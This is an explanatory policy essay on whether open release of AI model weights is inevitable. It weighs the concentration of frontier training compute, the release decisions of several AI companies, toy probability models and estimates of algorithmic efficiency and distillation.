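# The frontier-compute objection to the claim that open release of AI models is inevitable

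## The argument that withholding model weights is pointless

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on a huge body of text and other data. Most of the leading American companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (an API). Others publish it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is a stricter term, which the Brookings Institution, in *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, uses for models whose developers also disclose the training code and information about the training data.

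According to the inevitability argument, withholding a model's weights is pointless because someone will release an equivalent model anyway. The frontier-compute objection is that few actors can train the most capable models, so their decisions affect what the public can get and when.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its finished weights, at two bytes each, would fill about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Much of the dispute is about this contrast between the compute needed to train a model and the storage needed to hold its weights.

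The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given time. Leading companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. Outsiders can usually test only the released models, so comparisons between open and closed models tend to understate how far open models are behind the frontier.

### Why nobody can recall a release

The two camps agree that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favor of open weights that Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI also signed, acknowledges that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), adds that users can get around a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little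 further on their own data).

The American company Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. As it explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned versions of its models to comply with harmful requests and then measured what those versions could do. It did this because a model's refusals offer no lasting protection once outsiders have the weights.

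A developer can shut off a model it hosts, but not copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide.

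Nobody can undo a mistaken release, which is a reason for caution. The inevitability argument also relies heavily on this irreversibility, because a single release, by anyone in any country, makes that model permanently available.

### The case for inevitability

Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching group fast.ai made this argument in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which opposed a white paper calling for government standards on the development of frontier models. Howard called the attempt to control the use of AI "pointless and ineffective". He argued that weights are easy to copy and that people who want them badly enough can resort to bribery, blackmail or theft. Richer and more scrupulous organizations could train their own model for about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies and most governments could afford. He also did not think that limits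 on training compute would hold, because gamers owned more computing capacity than the AI industry did and volunteers could pool it over the internet, as they had for the scientific projects Folding@Home and SETI@Home.

In that essay, Howard predicted that controls would fail, but his main fear was that regulation would leave the full models in the hands of a few companies, which can happen only if regulation does keep them from most people. The two claims are consistent if he meant that controls would stop the public but not the rich and the ruthless. His prediction is then about who obtains a model privately, not about open release. A thief or rival government that has obtained a powerful model has little reason to release it publicly.

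Tom Bedor (2026) argues in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* that open models are coming whatever policymakers or business leaders want. Bedor wrote it in July 2026, after the release of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Part of the evidence is the history of encryption. When Phil Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP in 1991, the US government regarded encryption as military technology and opened a criminal investigation. It also let Netscape export only a weakened version of SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic. Many Americans ended up using the weak version too because it was easier to obtain, while strong encryption spread around the world regardless. Courts eventually held that publishing encryption source code is protected speech, and the government relaxed its controls.

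Bedor also lists who stands to gain from publishing weights. Nvidia sells chips whichever model runs on them. Startups such as Thinking Machines expect to earn their money from services around a model. Business customers will want cheaper models for simple tasks, and Google or Meta might give models away to undercut a competitor's advertising business. Bedor also argues that a ban on Chinese models would achieve little, because nobody can say whether a model is still Chinese after an American company fine-tunes it.

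A more careful version of the argument comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation was enormously costly, but governments could more or less enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI, because the core techniques are well known and adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to restrict open weights, then API access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo all of it.

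Kapoor and Narayanan recognize that chips are physical too. They consider US export controls on chips a modest and defensible way to keep a lead in innovation, but a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open weights and API access already put the public at most a few months behind. That estimate combines two kinds of access. A company can monitor API users and cut them off, but it can do neither once it has released the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that restricting access might help in the short run, though they want governments to invest mainly in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their argument does not depend on a delay of a few months being worthless.

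### What the argument has to assume

For restraint to be pointless, three things have to be true:

1. Someone else can train an equivalent model.
2. At least one of those able to train it will publish it.
3. This will happen soon enough that one developer's restraint makes no useful difference.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue mostly for the first and partly for the third. Bedor's list of commercial motives bears on the second, but it is weaker than it looks. A business that wants a cheap model for simple tasks does not need a frontier model, and Thinking Machines says its Inkling models are not at the frontier. These motives make it very likely that somebody will keep publishing good models, but they give much less reason to expect that anyone will publish the best ones.

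Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and campaigns for them, has doubts on this point. Giving away one product to sell more of another is a familiar strategy, but as Lambert remarked on Interconnects AI, nobody has ever done it with something that "costs a trillion dollars to make". He also disagrees with Bedor's view that policy amounts to noise. In July 2026 he wrote on the same site that Washington's most likely next step was to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models above a certain level of capability, which he thought would be a big mistake.

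The most dependable publishers of strong open models have been Chinese companies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a clampdown ever since DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, but the releases have continued. He also thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. Beijing has since moved some way toward control. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these would cover the overseas deployment of some models but not access through APIs. Six days later, ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, an account with ties to Chinese state media announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration process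 for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Chinese companies can still release open models, but there is now a process that one government could use to stop several of the likeliest publishers at once.

Premise 2 is plausible largely because it says "at least one". Suppose, for illustration, that every developer able to train a certain model has a one-in-five chance of publishing it, and that they all decide independently. With twenty such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. With three, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Real developers watch one another and answer to the same governments, so the exact figures mean little, but the number of capable developers matters a great deal. When that number is small, believing the argument can also make its conclusion true. If each of three companies publishes because it expects the other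 two to, they will all have been right, even though none of them had to publish.

### "Eventually" and "now"

"Someone will release this capability eventually" is a much weaker claim than "someone will release a frontier model now", but it is easy to mistake the first for the second. Suppose a company finishes the most capable model in the world today, and an equivalent will appear with open weights in *T* months whatever the company does. Withholding the weights then delays public access to the capability by *T* months. This is pointless only if *T* is close to zero, and *T* need not be close to zero even if eventual release is certain.

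For some developers, the safety benefit of withholding weights really is zero. Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling after internal tests, trials by four outside organizations and the fine-tuning experiment. A large part of its reasoning was that people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in the dangerous domains it had tested. The inevitability argument is most secure here because it rests on a present fact rather than a forecast. As Thinking Machines itself points out, though, the balance will change as its models approach the frontier.

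The evidence suggests that open models reach the capabilities of frontier closed models only after a delay. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, summarizes his own position as explaining why open models will constantly trail closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, puts it at about six months. People can reasonably doubt that such a short delay is worth much, but that objection accepts that the delay exists.

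### Two kinds of target

Whether a delay matters also depends on what a policy is trying to prevent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the fact that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching any particular past model quickly gets cheaper. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop.

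Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. For example, a government may want to know how fast the leading companies are advancing, or to limit how many players can build the largest clusters, which may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. That level stays the same while the price of reaching it falls. Export controls on chips may be realistic for frontier targets, but Toner calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement.

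She revises the uranium comparison to match. If advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium a bomb required, inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. This comparison is better than saying that AI has no bottleneck, because a new capability can have a real bottleneck that gradually disappears.

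The inevitability argument is therefore strong against a plan to keep a fixed capability from the public permanently. Toner accepts the argument in that case and does not want such a plan. The argument is much weaker as advice to a company that has a frontier model now. Toner thinks developers do something valuable by keeping such models private, even though open equivalents arrive months or years later, because the delay gives others time to prepare.

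### How far the encryption comparison reaches

The history of encryption is the best concrete evidence that governments fail at this sort of control, and part of it applies well to model weights. Published weights cross borders as easily as PGP did. Bedor's warning about SSL also applies, because when a strong foreign model is already free to download, a domestic restriction mostly burdens the people who obey it.

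The legal part of the argument is weaker. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. An analysis in Lawfare describes *Bernstein*, the 1990s case behind the slogan that code is speech, as foundational "in the imaginations of Silicon Valley". It also mentions a federal appeals court that sided against distributing design files for 3D-printed guns, with one judge dissenting. American courts may still protect the publication of weights, but the encryption rulings do not settle the question.

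The comparison is weakest on the point that matters most to premise 1, which is how hard the product is to recreate. PGP consisted entirely of source code. One programmer wrote it, and another who understood the mathematics could have written something equivalent at home. Strong encryption was easy both to copy and to reinvent, so officials who wanted to contain it had to prevent both. A frontier model is also easy to copy, but someone who has read every paper on how to train one still needs to find the chips, data and engineers to produce the weights.

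Alexander recalls assuming the opposite. He was among those who objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to be open, because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with a copy could then have become a frontier laboratory, and AI would have been much like PGP. As it turned out, Alexander writes, people who hold open weights can use a model but not improve on it. This is slightly overstated, because they can fine-tune the model for their own purposes, but they cannot train its successor without a great deal of compute.

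As Howard recognized, someone who stole a model would avoid the cost of producing it. Falling costs remove this barrier more slowly, but once a small firm can afford to reproduce a capability, the encryption precedent applies to that capability almost in full. For a model at the frontier today, PGP shows how quickly copies would spread after a release, but not how many others could have made the original.

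## The objection: few developers can train frontier models, so their choices matter

The frontier-compute objection begins with the point that no one can publish an equivalent of a frontier model without first training one. Training takes an enormous amount of scarce computing hardware, and few organizations have enough. The public can get a frontier model's weights only if one of those organizations publishes them or if they are leaked or stolen. A norm, law or commercial incentive that changes what these few organizations do therefore also changes which models people can download, and when.

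The objection is strongest when the frontier includes models that companies have built but not released, since these are the hardest for anyone else to match. Someone who accepts the objection must grant that the decision whether to publish makes a difference, but could still conclude that the few companies with enough compute ought to publish everything.

### Who holds the compute

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, calls companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute "compute-poor".

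Compute spending covers more than training, so a tenfold gap in spending does not necessarily mean a tenfold gap in the largest training run. Most of the money goes to experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Howard's 2023 figure of about $100 million for training a model therefore seems to understate the cost of becoming a frontier developer. According to Epoch AI, the frontier companies will soon have data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

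The size of data centers is also evidence that few developers can train frontier models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling units visible in satellite photographs to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then combined this with sales figures to estimate how many Huawei chips were inside. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly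 exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

China's main difficulty is making chips. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

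But Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article relaying figures from the South China Morning Post, puts China's use of foreign cloud services at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's. Many customers presumably share that capacity, so no single developer could use all of it to train one model, but a count of data centers inside China omits it.

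The gap also depends on what the US government allows Nvidia to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that if China could import three million H200 chips in 2026, it would gain a level of computing power that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029. A change in export policy could therefore reduce the concentration of compute.

### How much one developer's restraint is worth

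The illustration in the previous section, in which each capable developer has a one-in-five chance of publishing, also gives a way to measure what restraint achieves. Suppose *n* developers can train a certain model and each publishes it with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. One developer's restraint is decisive only if all the others withhold the model too, and the chance of that is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). In this toy model, with *p* at 0.2, the results are:

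| Developers able to train the model | Chance that at least one publishes | Chance that one developer's restraint is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 49% | 64% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 13% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.4% |

An executive who says "if we don't publish it, someone else will" is nearly always right when twenty developers could build the model, but wrong more often than not when only three could. Both cases can apply to the same company at once, because many firms can match its older models and very few can match its newest one.

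The value of *p* is invented, and the assumption of independence is false. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese companies began publishing weights after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1. One was Baidu, which had been committed to closed models until it opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. When developers imitate each other, one release makes others more likely, so a company that withholds its weights may also prevent releases by others. But once a rival has given away a comparable model, a company has less to gain from keeping its own private.

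Developers can also make the same choice because they answer to the same government. Suppose three companies would all publish if their government allowed it, and the chance that it does is one in five. The chance that at least one company publishes is then 20 percent, and it would still be 20 percent with twenty such companies. If the three decided independently, each with a 20 percent chance of publishing, it would be 49 percent. A long list of capable developers is therefore weaker evidence of inevitability when most of them are in one country.

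Developers also differ in how willing they are to publish. If two cautious companies each have a 5 percent chance of publishing a model and an eager one has a 90 percent chance, the chance that at least one publishes is about 91 percent. If both cautious companies commit to never publishing, that falls only to 90 percent. If the eager company's chance drops to 20 percent instead, the total falls to 28 percent. If the eager company is certain to publish, the others' restraint can at most delay the release. For anyone who wants to affect what becomes public, the important developer is the most willing one that can train the model, which may not be the one with the best model.

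### Why companies publish, and why they stop

In *Open Weight Durability*, James Betker (2026) argues that open-weight models are "not an inevitability", although he is fond of them. They are extremely expensive to train, he writes, and almost certainly do not pay for themselves at any company that releases them. He disagrees with writers who treat a steady supply of willing publishers as a fact about the technology, and attributes the current supply to overinvestment in AI, the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else, the prestige of open development and lax regulation, any of which could change.

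Betker's most useful claim is that companies publish when they are behind. He doubts that a Chinese company would release the weights of a model that beat Claude or GPT. He thinks the people who run these companies would publish less if withholding became valuable enough, though he does not consider them hypocrites. He wants a business model that makes open releases last and, like Bedor, points to Nvidia's interest in selling chips.

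Meta is his main example, and it has changed course several times. It launched its Llama models with open weights in February 2023, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was keeping a new model, Muse Spark, primarily for its own products. By August the company was promoting openness again. It released Muse Glimmer, a set of small models that run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

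Meta kept that promise on October 15 by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open, described in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the same model under a new name. The license lets many developers, but not all, use it for free. But Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier. AiSeek (2026), a technology news summary site, counts only Glimmer and Muse Spark Open as open models in the series. Meta currently publishes the weights of a model a step below its best.

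Alibaba's record is similarly uneven. According to Epoch AI, it had published most of its Qwen models since mid-2024 but kept the best ones closed. On August 3, 2026, it promised to release the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). That same week, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned with its next open model.

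Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16 as a closed model. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers can use it only through the company's API and apps. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) adds that Alibaba promised to make smaller versions available soon. The launch only loosely fits the pattern Betker would predict, in which a developer stops publishing just as it catches up. Alibaba claimed that the model outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, but Stan notes that on another test in Alibaba's own charts it scored 48.5, well below the 67.2 of Kimi K3.1, a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company.

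Moonshot is also the best counterexample to the idea that companies hold back their strongest work. On July 17, 2026, it announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it described on its Kimi site as its most capable. The company said the model's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights ten days after the announcement (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026).

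Moonshot's shortage of compute gave it a reason to publish K3's weights. Three days after the announcement, it had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations run K3 on their own hardware, spreading it far beyond what Moonshot could support. This complicates the frontier-compute objection, because scarce compute limits who can train a strong model but may also make those who manage it more willing to release the weights.

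Amazon has no such shortage, yet it released Ergo on December 1, 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes Ergo as the company's first internally developed open-weight model, with 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon (2026) says that customers want to run models on their own hardware and customize them with their own data. Amazon also designs chips and has optimized Ergo for them, so it can profit when people run the model even if they pay nothing for the weights.

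Both companies trailed the best closed models when they published, so neither case refutes Betker. But both show that a company can have solid commercial reasons to release a very strong model, and that having plenty of compute does not by itself make a company secretive. If Betker's pattern holds, the leaders will usually keep their newest models private, and the public will get equivalent capabilities once the most capable company willing to publish catches up. Until then, whether the public has open access depends on the leaders' choices, while the choices of companies like Moonshot determine how long that period lasts.

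### Amodei's proposals and the industry letter

The release of Kimi K3 set off an argument in Washington over whether the government should restrict open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of copying American models. Much of the industry responded with the open letter of July 24 supporting open weights. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety as a cover for its commercial interests.

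Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks it hardly matters whether such a model is open, and that the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. He also worries that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier in this respect, but he sees no use in forbidding American businesses to run them, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

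Instead he proposes three measures:

- The United States should sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

The case for chip controls rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more compute. Amodei argues that because China can make few chips itself, it "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". The hardware estimates make this plausible for the next few years. Epoch AI also thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though it is less sure about the longer run and does not rule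 out an algorithmic breakthrough. But Amodei's claim is about surpassing the United States, and a Chinese company that stays behind the American frontier can still train a dangerously capable model and publish it. Amodei says only that chip controls help indirectly with misuse, which seems right.

His proposals could also benefit Anthropic commercially, since chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. He acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that this has never been his goal. The commercial benefit is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it is not evidence against it.

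The letter's signers argue for open weights on grounds other than inevitability. In the text Microsoft published, they argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, reduce dependence on any one supplier, and lower prices. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They would address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial rules, without restricting ordinary distillation.

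Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he doubts that they generally help defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even if all went well. He wants tests to settle such questions before release. The signers could fairly answer that testing one model cannot show how much the public gains from having many people study and improve it.

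The two sides are closer on whether policy matters than they look. The signers write that a strong AI ecosystem is "not a foregone conclusion", and they ask the government to give startups and researchers more compute and to avoid premature restrictions. In the toy model's terms, they want a larger *n* and a *p* that stays high. These requests would make little sense if open release were going to happen regardless. Signing also did not commit anyone to publishing a frontier model, and Google and OpenAI, which both signed, generally keep their most advanced models closed.

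### Which developers each measure could reach

Norms of restraint have the most influence on companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already withhold their best models. Persuading these companies to keep doing so is worthwhile as long as nobody else can match the models, but it does not influence what Moonshot releases.

An American law requiring testing would cover Meta and Amazon, and could plausibly extend to the American services that distribute model files and host models for customers. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open, for example, relied on Hugging Face and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Congress applied the requirement to foreign models too, it could keep untested ones off the major American platforms, but a Chinese company could still publish its weights in China, and anyone in the world might copy them from there.

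Chip controls affect Chinese developers before they train anything, whether or not they plan to release the model openly. The controls are powerful but indiscriminate, since they slow Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max as well as Moonshot's open Kimi. They don't restrict Meta or Amazon. They also leave an obvious gap, because Chinese developers can rent chips from foreign cloud services. The US government could try to close it with rules for the companies that rent out the chips. Restrictions on distillation would mainly affect developers that depend on the outputs of closed models, and the companies that sell those outputs would have to do much of the enforcing.

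Only the Chinese government could directly stop Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba from publishing. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to work, so Beijing would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because China has as much reason to fear them as anyone. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 could give it some of the legal means to stop publication, but they would fall far short of an agreement on which models are too dangerous to publish.

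## The reply that better methods and distillation remove the need for frontier compute

The compute required to reach any given capability falls every year, and a developer that is behind can reduce it further by training its model on the outputs of a stronger model. If these savings are large enough, many developers that don't own large data centers can also match a frontier model.

### The access effect and the performance effect

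*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates spending to capability in two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on hardware, which gives it *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations of training compute. Its methods turn those operations into a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Cheaper chips raise *f*ₕ, and better methods raise *f*ₐ.

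Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. But the same improvement also has a performance effect, which is that actors can get higher performance from any budget, including the largest.

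Their example has three actors: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model that has an unspecified "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, then the individual. By that time, the large investor can train models with capabilities well beyond X.

This supports the reply if the target is a fixed capability X, since everyone can eventually reach it, but it supports the objection if the target is the frontier, because the largest investors keep getting there first. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra compute brought almost no improvement and everyone else could catch up.

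In the basic model, spending stays constant and everyone has the same methods. Pilz and colleagues think that relaxing these assumptions mostly favors the leaders, who have increased their spending faster than others and now publish less about their methods. Actors in the model can also use only what they train themselves. Publishing weights breaks that assumption, because the individual then gets X at the same time as the company.

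### Scharre's forecast

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the access effect in dollars. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) assumes that better methods halve the required compute every 8.4 months and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Over two years, better methods would then cut the cost of training an equivalent model by a factor of about 7.2 and cheaper hardware by about 1.9, for a combined factor of about 14. Scharre put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million in 2022, so an equivalent would cost about $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

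An actor cut off from better chips would still benefit from better methods and would pay about $7 million in 2024. Scharre therefore expected export controls to leave such actors only two to three years behind the frontier, as long as the methods remained widely available. He also expected the frontier to become an oligopoly. A leading model would cost $1.5 billion to train in 2026, and an equivalent model would cost about $30 million to train in 2029.

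These are projections from March 2024, and they cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Scharre adds that as the price falls, it becomes more likely that someone who can afford to train the model will also be willing to publish it.

### How long a tenfold gap lasts

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a capability by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with a tenth of the compute can match today's frontier model after ln 10 / ln *r* years. If *r* is 3, for illustration, the wait is 2.1 years. If distillation cuts the compute needed by another factor of three, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold and the wait falls to 1.1 years.

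Threefold is close to the usual historical estimate, but newer estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models from scratch using public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares released models, excluding distilled ones. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach each level of capability.

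| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| Illustrative rate | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 5-fold | 1.4 to 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 1 year |
| MIRI | 20-fold (80% interval 2 to 200) | 9 months |

The estimates from Ho and MIRI already include gains from distillation, so applying another threefold saving would count distillation twice. The estimates are also shaky. In MIRI's full post, the measured rate ranges from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the capability level, and one commenter objects that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Still, his tenfold figure fits this question best, because a developer trying to catch up can use every kind of saving.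 It suggests a wait of about a year.

That is the time needed to match today's frontier model, and the leaders will have moved further ahead by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows just as fast and everyone's methods improve threefold a year, each developer's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level in ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months. With the threefold saving from distillation, it takes a little over five months. The lag is short because everyone is moving quickly, but the follower has not gained on the leader and must keep expanding its compute just to avoid falling further behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's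 at threefold.

All of these rates measure the cost of training a model, which is easy to confuse with the price of using one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that better algorithms cut the price of reaching a fixed test score with open models by about threefold a year, and takes the similarity to the training rate as a sign that the two measurements agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the two rates have different causes and that distillation explains most of the fall in the price of use. If so, many cheap models exist only because someone first paid for an expensive one. A lower price lets more people use a capability, including for harm, but it does not mean more developers could have produced it independently.

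### GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, in January 2026. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, close to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as much.

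If methods improved threefold a year, they would explain only a 1.7-fold saving over that period, leaving a factor of nearly seven unexplained. At Ho's tenfold rate, they would explain a threefold saving and leave a factor of almost four. General progress in methods would have to be about 170-fold a year to account for the whole difference.

Distillation may explain part of the rest. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs, although the accusation does not establish how much those outputs contributed to Kimi K2.5. Moonshot could also copy methods that others had already shown to work. And both companies know which tests outsiders use, so a model may do better on those tests than on other work.

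The estimates could also be wrong. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative". Its uncertainty ranges for the two scores, 146.4 to 157.6 and 145.1 to 154.6, mostly overlap, so the models' true scores may be equal or several points apart.

Other models in the same data suggest that much of the difference existed before the six months began. Alibaba published an open Qwen3 model two weeks before GPT-5 came out. It scored 145.8 with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four points lower than GPT-5 with a fourteenth of the compute. The size of the difference also depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.5 would look 86 times more efficient than xAI's closed model Grok 4, which scored 147.4 on an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

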